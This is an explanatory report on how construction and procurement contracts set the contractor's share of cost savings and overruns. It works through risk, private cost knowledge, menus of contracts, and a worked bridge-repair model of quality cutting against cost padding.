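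The changing share can reward poor work when the final cost is near the target. Suppose the firms could save $3 million by doing poor work instead of very good work on a project that would otherwise cost exactly $100 million. With a separate pool, they would gain $1.5 million from the saving but lose $4 million through the score. With a changing share, they would receive 25% of the saving, or $750,000, whereas very good work would earn them nothing. For the same $3 million saving, the changing share favours poor work whenever very good work would bring the final cost to between $98.5 million and $104.5 million. The target is supposed to be the most likely result, so the changing share protects quality least where the final cost will probably fall. A separate pool avoids this problem, but the owner may have to pay a bonus on a project that is already over budget.

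The cap weakens both models. At a final cost of $125 million, the firms' half of the overrun is $12.5 million, which already exceeds the $12 million cap, so letting the work slip from ordinary to poor costs them nothing more.

The Northside alliance linked its pool for outstanding results to savings. Sydney Water was to receive 60% of any savings and the firms 40%, with half of Sydney Water's share going into the pool. From a saving of A$10 million, the firms would have received A$4 million directly and could have earned another A$3 million from the pool. One poor result would have halved their gain from savings, and two would have removed it. The ground was worse than the team had expected, and by August 2000 there were no savings. The pool therefore stayed at the modest sum Sydney Water had put in at the start, even though independent experts rated the project's safety outstanding. Jones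 describes the penalties for poor results as potentially severe, but without savings there was no gain for them to reduce.

### Helping, watching and free riding

Shared payment gives a firm a reason to care about costs that are not its own. On the Andrew project, Trafalgar John Brown built the platform's deck in a yard on land. Large North Sea decks usually left the yard about 97% complete, and another contractor finished them at sea. The Andrew deck was complete when it left the yard. The work at sea took seven days and cost £20 million less than the £27 million budget. Under separate contracts, Trafalgar John Brown would have had extra work to finish the deck on land, but the savings would have gone to someone else.

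The company's share of savings was 12%, however, so it earned about £2.4 million from the £20 million. A single contractor splitting the savings equally with the owner would have earned £10 million. A firm also bears only part of the cost of its own waste. If a firm with a 10% share and a fixed fee wastes $100, it loses $10, the other firms lose $40 between them and the owner loses $50. A firm can therefore *free ride*, or do less than its part while sharing in what the others achieve.

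Since limb 1 reimburses wages, a firm saves no money by sending fewer people, but it can gain by sending weaker ones. A talented project manager who prevents a mistake might save the firm the full cost of it on a fixed-price job, but only a tenth of that on the alliance. The Commonwealth of Australia and Hill Dickinson's *Painshare and gainshare provisions in alliancing contracts*, a law firm's guide, warn that firms may keep their best people for projects where they have more to lose.

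Fonti and co-authors (2017) treat free riding as a general problem of alliances with many partners, in which firms that hold back also discourage others from contributing. They studied a research consortium, where the stakes differ from those on a building site. But according to a summary by IESE Business School, members decided how much to contribute partly by watching similar organisations, which suggests that free riding can spread.

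Members can also watch each other for waste. A firm with a 10% share gains $10 for every $100 of waste it prevents at another firm, whereas under separate contracts it would gain nothing. But checking takes time and annoys colleagues, and most of the benefit goes to others, so each firm may leave it to the rest. The owner has the most to gain from checking, which is one reason the Commonwealth of Australia insists that owners put their own capable people into the alliance. Hill Dickinson says alliances work best among firms of similar size, because a dominant member can sway decisions, and that a large membership is hard to manage.

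Defenders of alliances answer that the firms "sink or swim together". Infrastructure BC points out that each firm's pain is proportional to its fee, so an overrun costs small and large firms the same fraction of their fees. This makes the sharing fair, but it doesn't give a firm any more reason to avoid its own waste.

A stronger defence is that free riding may do less harm than firms' failure to help each other under separate contracts. *Incentive structures in multi-partner project teams* presents a model in which group pay works better than individual pay if cooperation is valuable enough. Group pay can also work better if the members dislike unequal outcomes and do not find effort very burdensome. Large, uncertain projects probably meet the first condition more often than routine ones, since more of their problems involve more than one firm.

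Some evidence suggests that alliances reduce selfish behaviour. *Reducing opportunistic behaviour through a project alliance* (2011) followed a complex project whose parties replaced a design-and-build contract with an alliance at the end of their negotiations, and found that the shared incentives reduced opportunism. In a sample of 113 projects, *Collaborative contracting in projects* linked alliances and similar partnerships to better performance through better attitudes and teamwork. However, owners who want an alliance may also choose more cooperative firms, as BP deliberately did for Andrew, and neither finding rules this out.

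## Choosing the contractor's share: risk and private knowledge of costs

Practitioners usually set the contractor's share by custom or rule of thumb. Economists have tried to calculate it instead.

Sharing would be pointless if the county knew what the bridge repair ought to cost this contractor and the contractor did not mind risk. The county could then offer a fixed price that just covered an efficient job. The contractor would make every worthwhile saving, and the county would not overpay. Evans (2010) explains in *Menus of Linear Contracts in Procurement with Type-Dependent Reservation Utility* that economists get two theories by dropping different parts of this ideal case. If luck affects costs and the contractor dislikes risk, it will want payment for accepting a fixed price. If only the contractor knows its costs, it can hold out for a price meant for a more expensive firm. Either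 problem alone is a reason to set s below 1.

### What it costs to make a contractor bear risk

In *Efficient Incentive Contracts* (1980), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best share for a contractor that dislikes risk. A higher share makes the contractor try harder to save money, but it also exposes the contractor to more risk, so the client has to pay it a higher fee. The best share balances these two effects.

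Suppose a small repair will cost either $115,000 or $85,000, with equal probability, depending on what the crew finds under the surface. The county repairs many bridges, so it cares only about the average cost. Suppose also that the expected cost falls by $100 whenever the contractor's share grows by 1% of its current value, for instance from 50% to 50.5%.

If the county raises the contractor's share from 50% to 51%, the contractor therefore saves another $200. It keeps about $100 of this, but finding the savings takes extra trouble that it values at about $100, since it was already making every saving that took less than 50 cents' worth of trouble per dollar. The net benefit is the roughly $100 that goes to the county.

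The extra percentage point also makes the contractor lose another $150 if costs are high and gain another $150 if they are low. These would cancel out for a contractor that didn't mind risk. But suppose this contractor is short of money when costs are high, so a dollar is then worth 1.25 times as much to it as when costs are low. Losing $150 when costs are high is then as bad as losing $187.50 when they are low, so the change makes the contractor worse off by $18.75 on average. A guaranteed dollar is worth 1.125 on the same scale, the average of 1.25 and 1. The county must therefore add $18.75 / 1.125, or about $16.67, to the fee to make up for the extra risk.

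The $100 benefit exceeds the $16.67 cost, so the county should raise the contractor's share further. As the share rises, the county keeps less of each saving. It should stop at a share of about 86%, where one more percentage point saves about $117 and the county's 14% of that is $16.67, equal to the cost.

The same steps work with symbols. Let u be the cost uncertainty (here $15,000 either way), r the responsiveness of cost to a proportional increase in the share (here $10,000, or $100 for each hundredth), and β the value of a dollar to the contractor when costs are high, relative to its value when they are low. This β has nothing to do with the β in Laffont and Tirole's cost equation. The benefit of a slightly higher share equals its cost when

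(1 − s) × r ÷ s = u × (β − 1) ÷ (β + 1)

Dividing both sides by r and writing z for u ÷ r gives

1 ÷ s − 1 = z(β − 1) ÷ (β + 1)

and therefore

s* = 1 ÷ (1 + z(β − 1)/(β + 1))

With z = 1.5 and β = 1.25, s* is about 86%, so the best contract is close to a fixed price. Weitzman found shares this high striking. The contractor here clearly dislikes risk, and its costs depend more on luck than on the share. Both of these ought to favour leaving much of the risk with the client.

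If the contractor is indifferent to risk, β is 1 and the formula gives s* = 1, however uncertain the costs are. Such a contractor asks for no compensation when its share rises, so the client has no reason to set the share below 1.

The table shows how the best share changes with z and β.

| | β = 1 | β = 1.25 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0.5 | 100% | 95% | 86% | 75% |
| z = 1.5 | 100% | 86% | 67% | 50% |
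| z = 5 | 100% | 64% | 38% | 23% |

With z at 1.5, an equal split would be best only if the contractor valued a dollar five times as much when costs were high. That might be true of a small firm that a single overrun could bankrupt, but it fits poorly with a large contractor that has dozens of jobs. Large contractors often work under equal splits, so risk alone probably does not explain why clients choose 50%.

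The formula helps explain why clients treat some risks differently. A contractor has a lot of control over how quickly its crew works but almost none over a flood. For the flood, r is close to zero and z is enormous, so the contractor's share should be close to zero. Compensation events for severe weather have roughly this effect, as did the Channel Tunnel Rail Link's decision to pay 90% of very large overruns.

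One weakness of the formula is that it treats β as fixed, although β depends partly on the contract. A contractor whose costs are fully reimbursed has no reason to run short of money when the job goes badly, so its β would be near 1, and β would rise with the contractor's share. The relevant β is therefore the one at the share the parties finally choose, which is hard to know in advance. Greater aversion to risk can also raise the best share instead of lowering it. *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies to Motivate the Efficient Implementation of Distributed Energy* (Brown and Sappington, 2018) finds this in a model of electricity companies that manage small local energy projects.

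### When only the contractor knows what the job should cost

Now suppose the contractor doesn't mind risk at all. Under Weitzman's formula, the best contract would be a fixed price, but the county still has to decide what the price should be.

A contractor's *innate cost* is the amount it would spend if it made no special effort. Suppose this cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $100,000 and $120,000, and that the contractor knows the figure but the county does not. Any contractor can spend less by making an effort. Saving the first $10,000 takes effort worth $2,500, and saving a total of $20,000 takes effort worth $10,000. Beyond that point, each additional dollar of savings takes more than a dollar's worth of effort.

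Under a fixed price, every contractor saves the full $20,000. The contractor with the highest costs spends $100,000 and needs another $10,000 for its trouble, so it won't work for less than $110,000. To be sure of getting its bridge repaired, the county has to offer everyone that price. The contractor with the lowest costs accepts it, spends $80,000, and has $20,000 left after allowing for its trouble. Economists call this profit an *information rent*, because the contractor earns it only by knowing something the client doesn't.

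Full reimbursement eliminates the rent, but no contractor makes an effort to cut costs, and the county pays $110,000 on average. The other simple contract costs the county the same amount in this example, but it wastes money on rents rather than on unnecessary costs.

Suppose the county instead offers a target cost of $110,000, a target fee of $2,500 and an equal split. Each contractor saves $10,000, because it stops when saving another dollar would take 50 cents' worth of trouble. The highest-cost contractor finishes on target, and its fee just covers its trouble. The lowest-cost contractor finishes at $90,000 and earns a fee of $12,500. After its trouble, it is left with $10,000, half the rent it earned under the fixed price. On average the county pays $107,500, less than under either extreme, even though the example involves no risk.

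Other shares can be compared in the same way. In thousands of dollars, a share of s produces savings of 20s and trouble worth 10s². It also leaves the contractor with an average rent of 10s, because the average contractor is 10 cheaper than the costliest one and keeps a fraction s of the difference. The county's average payment is therefore

110 − 20s + 10s² + 10s = 110 − 10s + 10s²

which is lowest at s = 0.5. If the range of innate costs were only half as wide, the average rent would be 5s and the best share would be 0.75. A client that knows more about the contractor's costs can safely move closer to a fixed price.

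The calculation assumes that the county wants to pay as little as possible. A government might not object to a contractor's profit in itself, because the money still benefits somebody. In Laffont and Tirole's theory, a government wants to limit profits because it pays them out of taxes, and taxes do some economic damage. If raising taxes did no damage, the government could offer every contractor a generous fixed price and get the most efficient effort.

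### Letting the contractor choose

A single share gives low-cost and high-cost contractors the same terms. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, found that a government can do better by offering a menu of contracts with different shares and letting the contractor choose. The county doesn't need to know the contractor's innate cost beforehand, because the contractor's choice reveals it.

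The best menu for the bridge includes a fixed price of $100,000, full reimbursement with no fee, and a sharing contract with a target cost of $100,000, a fee of $5,000 and an equal split. The table shows each contractor's profit after allowing for its trouble.

| Contract | Innate cost $100,000 | Innate cost $110,000 | Innate cost $120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $10,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |
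| Equal split | $7,500 | $2,500 | −$2,500 |
| Full reimbursement | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The contractor with the lowest costs chooses the fixed price, the one with middling costs chooses the equal split, and the one with the highest costs chooses full reimbursement because it would lose money on the other two. A low-cost contractor expects to gain a lot from keeping a large share of any saving, whereas a high-cost contractor would pay a large share of an overrun under the same terms. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, a public summary written when Tirole received the prize, says that each producer picks the right contract out of self-interest.

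With the full menu, which has a separate contract for every possible innate cost, the county pays $106,670 on average. The contractor's share falls steadily from 1 for the contractor with the lowest innate cost to 0 for the one with the highest. As Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues (1987) put it in *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory*, more productive firms get stronger encouragement to make an effort.

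High-cost contractors get the weakest incentive, even though they appear to have the most room for improvement, because strengthening it would make it more profitable for a low-cost contractor to pretend to have high costs. *Natural monopoly*, a set of lecture slides from ISEG in Lisbon, explains this with two kinds of firm.

Suppose the contractor's innate cost is either $100,000 or $110,000. If the county wants the high-cost contractor to save $20,000, it has to pay $10,000 on top of the final cost of $90,000. A low-cost contractor could reach the same final cost by saving only $10,000, which takes effort worth $2,500, and keep the other $7,500. Any contract meant for low-cost contractors must therefore leave them at least $7,500, or they will choose the contract meant for high-cost ones.

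If the county asks the costly contractor to save only $10,000, the extra payment falls to $2,500. A cheap contractor could then reach the required final cost of $100,000 with no effort, but it would gain only $2,500, so its rent falls by $5,000. The weaker incentive also wastes $2,500 whenever the contractor is costly, because the costly contractor no longer makes $10,000 of savings that would have taken $7,500 worth of effort. For a county that wants to pay as little as possible, the exchange is worthwhile if more than a third of contractors are cheap. ISEG's version gives the same general result, with a weaker incentive for the costly firm when cheap firms are more common or taxes do more damage.

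The cheap contractor can keep its full incentive, since no firm is cheaper and able to imitate it.

### Why the options can be straight lines

Laffont and Tirole's solution is a menu of ordinary sharing contracts, in which the fee changes by the same amount for every dollar of cost. A menu could in principle contain much more complicated contracts. For example, the client could tell each contractor to finish at one exact cost and punish any difference, but then a week of rain could ruin an honest firm.

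In the bridge example, the best fee for a final cost of C thousand dollars is (120 − C)² ÷ 80. The fee is 20 at a cost of 80, 5 at a cost of 100 and zero at a cost of 120. Its graph is a curve that slopes downwards and gradually flattens. Evans explains that when the fee has this shape, the client can replace the curve with its tangents, the straight lines that touch it at one point each. Each tangent is a sharing contract, and its slope is the contractor's share. A contractor does best on the line that touches the curve at the cost the contractor expects.

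If the contractor doesn't mind risk, unpredictable weather doesn't change its choices under these contracts. A rain delay that adds $5,000 to the cost and a dry month that saves $5,000 change the fee by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the average fee stays the same. If the contractor dislikes risk, straight-line contracts are not always the best. A client dealing with both a contractor's dislike of risk and its private knowledge of costs therefore can't just calculate Weitzman's share and Laffont and Tirole's menu separately and combine them. Laffont and Tirole warned against treating the straight-line result as a general rule.

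Evans adds a complication that arises when low-cost firms can also earn more elsewhere. A drug company may be able to sell its product privately instead of to the government, and a defence firm may have foreign customers. The client then has to pay a low-cost firm enough to make it turn down the other work. That gives a high-cost firm a reason to pretend its costs are low, the opposite of the usual problem. A menu of sharing contracts may still work or may fail completely, depending on how the firms' outside profits vary with their costs.

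Competition can also help the client. In *Auctioning Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985), several firms bid by announcing their expected costs, and the winner gets a sharing contract. The lower the winner's announced cost, the larger its share of any overrun, so a firm that bids unrealistically low to win the job bears more of the consequences. The winner's fixed payment also depends on the second-lowest announcement, so a close rival reduces its profit.

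A menu only works if the contractor trusts the client to stick to it. By choosing the fixed price, a contractor reveals that its costs are low, and the county could then offer it less for the next bridge. Caillaud and colleagues point out that a firm unsure how the planner will use its announcement will take that uncertainty into account before it announces anything. A low-cost contractor might choose reimbursement now to get a better price later.

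### How much two contracts can achieve

A menu with endless options would be hard for county officials to explain to their contractors. *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation* (Rogerson, 2003) examines a menu with just two, a fixed price and full reimbursement. If every innate cost within a range is equally likely, offering this pair instead of reimbursement alone reduces the client's average payment by at least three-quarters as much as the best possible menu would.

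The bridge example is exactly at this minimum. The county offers a choice between a fixed price of $100,000 and reimbursement, and contractors with innate costs below $110,000 take the fixed price. The average payment falls from $110,000 to $107,500, while the best menu would lower it to $106,670. Sappington reports in *Contracting with Private Knowledge of Production Capacity* that the client still gets at least 75% of the best menu's gain when the supplier also has private knowledge of how much it can produce.

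Rogerson's result is less reliable when high costs are more likely than low ones. A fixed price high enough to attract many firms then gives the lowest-cost firms large rents, and a lower price attracts almost no firms. Chu and Sappington (2007), in *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, therefore replaced the fixed price with a sharing contract and kept reimbursement as the other option. This pair always secures more than 73% of the best attainable gain in the cases they studied, and 89% when all innate costs in a wide range are equally likely. For the bridge, the sharing contract would have a target cost of $100,000, a fee of about $4,440 and a contractor's share of two-thirds. The average payment would be $107,040.

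Chu and Sappington describe each case with two numbers. The *spread* is the width of the range of innate costs divided by the largest net benefit that effort can produce (the benefit minus the trouble it takes). In the bridge example the spread is 2, because the range is $20,000 wide and the largest net benefit is $10,000. The second number, δ, measures how likely high costs are. At δ = 1 all costs in the range are equally likely, and at δ = 4 only one contractor in sixteen has an innate cost in the lower half of the range.

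With a spread of 10 and δ = 4, pairing a fixed price with reimbursement achieves only 18.75% of the best attainable gain, while pairing sharing with reimbursement achieves about 80%.

The table converts the percentages for δ = 4 into dollars for the bridge, with the cheapest contractor's innate cost still at $100,000. Each figure is the average saving compared with reimbursement alone.

| Highest innate cost | Spread | Average innate cost | Best menu | Sharing and reimbursement | Fixed price and reimbursement |
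|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | 2 | $116,000 | $6,420 | $6,400 | $6,000 |
| $140,000 | 4 | $132,000 | $3,670 | $3,600 | $2,000 |
| $200,000 | 10 | $180,000 | $270 | $220 | $50 |

In the last row, the fixed price attracts about one contractor in forty and the sharing contract about one in five. The sharing contract is four times as good, but the difference is only $170 on a job that costs $180,000 on average. Even the best menu hardly helps, because any contract that encouraged a typical, high-cost contractor to make an effort would give low-cost contractors too much profit.

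The case for sharing is stronger in the middle row, where the sharing pair saves the county $1,600 more than the fixed-price pair, a little over 1% of the average cost. Every contractor takes the sharing contract, which has a contractor's share of 60%, so the county could drop the reimbursement option at no loss. That would leave an ordinary target-cost contract, which would achieve 98% of what the best menu could.

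Chu and Sappington also ran simulations in which mid-range costs were the most likely, as they often are in practice. In the cases they tabulated, the sharing pair secured at least 84% of the best gain, while the fixed-price pair secured as little as 25%. An and Zhang (2018) found in *Simple menus of cost-based contracts with monotone optimal effort* that the fixed-price pair can also perform very poorly if the best level of effort is higher for costlier firms.

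A client that knows very little may still prefer to offer the contractor a choice between a fixed price and reimbursement. In Chu and Sappington's model, the client can calculate the contractor's share only if it knows how much trouble each saving causes the contractor. *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement* (Garrett, 2014) considers a client that doesn't know this and wants to minimize its worst-case average payment. Offering the choice between a fixed price and reimbursement achieves that.

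### Why clients rarely offer a menu

British regulators have offered utilities menus based on a version of Laffont and Tirole's model, according to the consultancy Oxera's *Menu regulation* (2018). But formal menus are rare elsewhere, and most clients offer a single contract. ISEG suggests that negotiation may partly serve the same purpose. A contractor that argues for a lower share and a higher target is in effect choosing one combination over others, as it would from a menu.

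Another explanation is that a menu often adds little. In the first bridge example, a single contract with an equal split lowered the average payment to $107,500, and the best menu saved only another $830. Brown and Sappington likewise found that letting an electricity company choose among sharing policies typically brought minimal gains.

Offering a menu of contracts can even cost the client money. *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2022) assumes that the contractor has *limited liability*, so the client can't make it pay back more than a certain amount. Whatever effort the contractor intends to make, it picks the contract that pays it the most for that effort, and so costs the client the most. If the client withdraws every contract except the one with the strongest incentive, the contractor will still take the job because its losses are limited,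 and it will usually try harder for less money. This result holds only if all contractors would agree on which contract has the strongest incentive. *Optimal Procurement Contract with Cost Overruns* (Thomas, 2019) also finds that a client should offer every firm the same terms when firms have limited liability and a job may overrun. Limited liability is a realistic assumption for alliances, since many of them cap a firm's losses at its fee.

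### Savings that lower quality

None of these calculations accounts for the contractor cutting quality to save money. In Chu and Sappington's model, the client buys one unit of a good whose quality is already fixed, and Weitzman's formula treats any reduction in cost as a benefit. A share of 86% gives the contractor a strong reason to pour over loose concrete as well as to work faster. If the inspector can't tell which the contractor did, the best share is probably lower than the calculated one, even for a contractor that doesn't mind risk and whose costs the client knows.

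## Quality cutting against padding: when an intermediate share beats both extremes

Homeowners seldom offer a builder a bonus for finishing a kitchen remodel on time, although delays are common and can make the house miserable to live in. Commercial construction contracts often include such a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, attribute the difference to the parts of the job that nobody measures. The completion date is easy to observe, but a homeowner can't write courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail into a contract, and a builder offered a bonus for speed would earn it partly by skimping on them. Commercial buildings are more standardized, so buyers can specify and monitor quality, which makes the bonus safer.

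A strong reward for what the client measures draws effort away from what the client doesn't measure. Economists call this the *multitask* argument. It applies directly to the contractor's share because cost is the best-measured part of a target-cost contract.

### How a reward for speed can buy worse work

In the simplest version, a contractor divides its time between two activities. The client can measure the first perfectly and the second not at all. The best reward for one more unit of the measured activity is then

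reward = B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ is what that unit is worth to the client, B₂ is what a unit of the unmeasured activity is worth, and k is how much of the unmeasured activity the contractor gives up for each extra unit of the measured one.

Suppose finishing the bridge a day sooner is worth $1,000 to the county, and each day gained means half a day less of careful checking for loose concrete. If a day of checking is worth $1,500, the county should pay $1,000 − $750 = $250 for each day gained. If a day of checking is worth more than $2,000, the formula gives a negative number, which means paying the contractor to go slower. But a contractor can slow down at no expense, so the county would do better to pay nothing for speed.

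Holmström and Milgrom's homeowner is an extreme case. They assume that the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work for a flat fee and doesn't mind how it divides its time, so it follows the homeowner's wishes. They also assume that the job is worthless if the unmeasured part gets no attention. Even the smallest bonus for speed then makes hurrying pay better than taking care, so the builder spends all its time hurrying. The flat fee is therefore best even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Real builders have some pride in their work, so a small bonus would probably shift only part of their attention. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest a more mundane reason why these bonuses are missing: homeowners change the design so often that no deadline would remain valid.

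Fast food provides some support for the theory. The big American chains own about 30% of their restaurants and franchise the rest. Franchisees pay royalties of at most 10% of sales and keep what remains, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit reward for sales or profit. A franchisee also owns the long-term value of the restaurant, and so loses money by letting it run down. A salaried manager doesn't own that value, so a strong reward for this month's sales would give the manager a reason to neglect it. This pattern fits the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations. A bridge contractor is more like the manager, because somebody else owns the deck when it starts to break up.

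In *Provision of Quality and Power of Incentive Schemes in Regulated Industries*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) used concern for quality to explain why governments reimburse any of a firm's costs. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the theory, quality suffers when a manager is impatient, because he collects the savings now and cares little about what customers discover later.

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, points out that a client can encourage hard-to-measure work either by paying for quality directly, however poor the measure, or by weakening the reward for whatever competes with quality. An alliance's separate pool for good workmanship does the first, and a contractor's share below 100% does the second.

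### Which measurements belong in the contract

The direct method requires something to measure. Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) shows that an extra measurement can improve a contract if and only if it gives the client information about the agent's hidden action beyond what the client can infer from the outcome. This is called the *informativeness principle*.

Let x be the outcome that the contract already uses, y the extra signal and e the hidden action. The signal has no value if the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors,

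f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) × h(y | x)

because the second factor doesn't depend on e. Once the client knows x, every value of y is as likely after careful work as after careless work.

Under this principle, a signal can be valuable even when the contractor cannot control it. The table gives invented probabilities that the bridge deck cracks within five years.

| Winters | Careful repair | Careless repair |
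|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5% | 35% |
| Harsh | 60% | 70% |

After mild winters, a crack is seven times as likely under careless work as under careful work, but after harsh winters it is only about 1.2 times as likely. Because a crack is stronger evidence of bad work after a mild winter, the county's contract should penalize cracks heavily after mild winters and only lightly after harsh ones.

By the same reasoning, if householders can make a burglary less likely but can't affect how much a burglar takes, an insurer should charge a fixed deductible for any burglary and pay the rest. The size of the loss isn't evidence of how well the householder guarded against burglary.

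Holmström's result covers even very unreliable signals. Tying a small payment to such a signal improves the agent's incentive, and if the payment is small enough, the added risk hardly matters to a cautious agent. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2018) reports that economists see this as perhaps the most robust result in the theory of moral hazard. But the result assumes that the signal is free, and it doesn't show how much the signal is worth. Holmström also warned that the result may fail if the parties consider only simple contracts, such as linear ones.

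Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that the client gains nothing by monitoring the agent's action if the agent doesn't mind risk, because the client can make such an agent bear the whole outcome. Inspecting the bridge can still be useful, because even a fixed-price contractor doesn't bear the damage from a deck that fails later.

### A model with both failures

The following model is original to this report and uses assumed numbers. It includes only quality cutting and padding, combined in one contract, and omits other factors such as the contractor's dislike of risk and private knowledge of costs.

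The county pays K + (1 − s)C, where C is the actual cost and K is a fixed sum. This is the target-cost formula rearranged, with K equal to the target fee plus s times the target cost. All amounts below are in thousands of dollars.

The contractor can lower C by q through hidden quality cutting, which costs it q²/2a in trouble and the risk of getting caught. It can also raise C by p through padding, which brings it a private benefit of bp − p²/2d. The benefit might be work for idle employees, a spare machine for the next job, or an easier life. The first padded dollar is worth b, and each further one is worth a little less. *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies* (Bougheas and Worrall, 2001) makes a similar assumption and lists ways firms pad, such as raising salaries and expense claims or charging other equipment to the project. In 1989 the US government recovered $200 million from the defence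 contractor Sundstrand, which had mixed its commercial costs with the government's.

Cutting quality by one more dollar gains the contractor s and costs it q/a in trouble, so it stops when the two are equal:

q = as

Padding by one more dollar gains the contractor b − p/d and costs it s, so

p = d(b − s)

as long as s is below b. At higher shares it doesn't pad at all.

Each dollar of quality cutting does the county h dollars of harm. Let a = 10, d = 30, b = 0.9 and h = 1.8. Under a fixed price, the contractor cuts quality by $10,000, which takes effort it values at $5,000 and does the county $18,000 of harm. The combined loss is $18,000 + $5,000 − $10,000 = $13,000. Under full reimbursement, the contractor pads the bill by $27,000 and gets a benefit worth $12,150, so the combined loss is $27,000 − $12,150 = $14,850.

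The county should care about the combined loss even though the contractor benefits from part of what it takes. If contractors compete for the job, they will accept a lower K when they expect to gain from padding or cutting, so most of the loss will fall on the county.

| Contractor's share | Quality cutting | Padding | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $27,000 | $14,850 |
| 25% | $2,500 | $19,500 | $10,600 |
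| 50% | $5,000 | $12,000 | $8,850 |
| 55% | $5,500 | $10,500 | $8,800 |
| 75% | $7,500 | $4,500 | $9,600 |
| 90% | $9,000 | $0 | $11,250 |
| 100% | $10,000 | $0 | $13,000 |

The best share is 55%. The contractor still cuts quality by $5,500 and pads by $10,500, so sharing moderates both failures and removes neither. It works because the worst cuts and the worst padding are the last ones. At a share of s, the last padded dollar costs a dollar and is worth only s to the contractor, so it wastes 1 − s. The last dollar of quality cutting saves a dollar but causes h of harm and s of trouble, so it wastes h − 1 + s. A slightly higher share reduces padding at the rate d and increases cutting at the rate a. The best share makes the two effects equal:

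d(1 − s) = a(h − 1 + s)

which gives

s* = (d − a(h − 1)) ÷ (a + d) = (30 − 8) ÷ 40 = 0.55

The loss changes slowly near the best share, so any share between 45% and 65% costs the county at most $200 more. Clients who choose an equal split by custom therefore don't need to know a, d and h precisely, provided the best share is somewhere in the middle.

### Better inspection supports a stronger share

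Suppose the county hires an inspector who taps the deck for hollow spots before the contractor pours new concrete. Hidden cutting becomes five times as hard, so *a* falls from 10 to 2. The best share rises to about 89% and the combined loss falls to about $2,200.

Most of the improvement comes from the inspection. If the county hired the inspector but kept the share at 55%, the loss would fall from $8,800 to about $4,100. Raising the share as well would remove another $1,800. But without the inspector, raising the share to 89% would increase the loss to about $11,100. Economists call inspection and strong cost incentives *complements*, because each is worth more when the client also has the other.

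*Three Factors Limiting the Power of Incentives*, an essay on regulating telephone companies, reaches the same conclusion and gives an example in which a government mistakenly introduced a cost incentive before quality standards. The British government privatized British Telecom in 1984 and capped its prices, which let the company keep its savings. Service soon deteriorated, and the authorities then had to set quality standards and find ways to verify them.

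The conclusion holds for inspection of quality, but inspection that catches padding has the opposite effect. If the county kept its quality inspection the same but hired an engineer who could tell three weeks' work from five, d might fall from 30 to 6. The formula would then give a negative share, so the best choice would be full reimbursement, with a loss of about $3,000. A client that can detect unnecessary work doesn't need the contractor to pay for it. If both kinds of inspection became five times as effective, the best share would stay at 55% and the loss would fall from $8,800 to about $1,760.

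This suggests that a client should choose a share based on what it can check. A county that has good concrete inspectors but doesn't know how long repairs take should move towards a fixed price. An experienced owner whose own engineers work alongside the crew, as in an alliance, can reimburse more of the cost.

Bougheas and Worrall find that the best contract for a regulated firm allows some padding, because the incentives needed to stop it would let low-cost firms keep larger profits. They conclude that evidence of padding doesn't by itself prove a breach if the parties designed the contract to allow some.

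### When an extreme is best

Full reimbursement is best in the model when a(h − 1) is at least as large as d. With the original a and d, this happens when each dollar saved by cutting quality causes $4 or more of harm. Cracks in a deck might cost the county $1.80 for every dollar the contractor saved, but a collapse would cost far more. *Three Factors* reports that the US defence department has often defended cost-plus contracts on these grounds when quality matters greatly and is hard to specify in advance. Critics have likewise argued that stronger cost incentives for power companies conflict with the safe operation of nuclear plants.

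At the other extreme, a fully fixed price is hard to justify. The contractor stops padding once its share reaches 90%, so raising the share to 100% only increases quality cutting. This is partly because the model leaves out genuine savings, such as a faster way to remove loose concrete. If the contractor can also make up to $20,000 of such savings, on the terms used earlier to calculate the best share when only the contractor knows its costs, the best share rises from 55% to 70%.

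Even so, lowering the contractor's share from 100% to 90% would sacrifice only about $100 of net benefit from honest savings, because the last savings a contractor makes under a fixed price are worth barely more than the effort they take. It would also reduce the loss from quality cutting by $1,750. Holmström applies this reasoning to multitask problems in general. Slightly weakening a reward that is perfect for one task sacrifices almost nothing on that task and brings a real gain on the others. A fixed price is exactly optimal only if hidden quality cutting is impossible or harmless. It may still be sensible for routine work, since a simple contract saves the cost of auditing the contractor's accounts.

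### Inspections that the contractor can game

The case for a strong share once inspection improves assumes that the inspection works. An inspector usually checks only some kinds of quality, and rewarding those can help or hurt the rest. Kaarbøe and Siciliani (2008), in *Multitasking, Quality and Pay for Performance*, study health services with one kind of quality that the purchaser can verify and one that it can't. They find that how strongly to reward the first depends critically on how that reward affects the second. For example, a crew that checks the thickness of new concrete may notice hollow spots along the way, or it may have no time left to look for them.

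People under pressure to produce good figures can also corrupt the measurement if they are able to alter those figures. Holmström describes how the US bank Wells Fargo set its branch managers ever higher sales goals and measured their performance daily, until some opened accounts without telling the customers. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure to raise test scores, investigators found cheating at 44 of 56 schools, and 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers.

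The bridge model can show how this changes the best share. Suppose the contractor can learn which spots the inspector will tap and repair only those, which makes hidden cutting as easy as it was before, with a = 10. The contractor's net gain from cutting quality is as²/2, so the trick raises that gain from s² to 5s², in thousands of dollars. The increase, 4s², is about $1,200 at a share of 55% and about $3,150 at 89%.

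If the trick costs $2,000, the contractor will use it at the higher share but not at the lower one. A county that trusted its inspector and raised the share to 89% would therefore lose about $11,100, plus the $2,000 spent on the trick. It would have done better to keep the old inspection and a share of 55%. The county would also be slow to notice, because the inspection report would be clean and the final cost unusually low.

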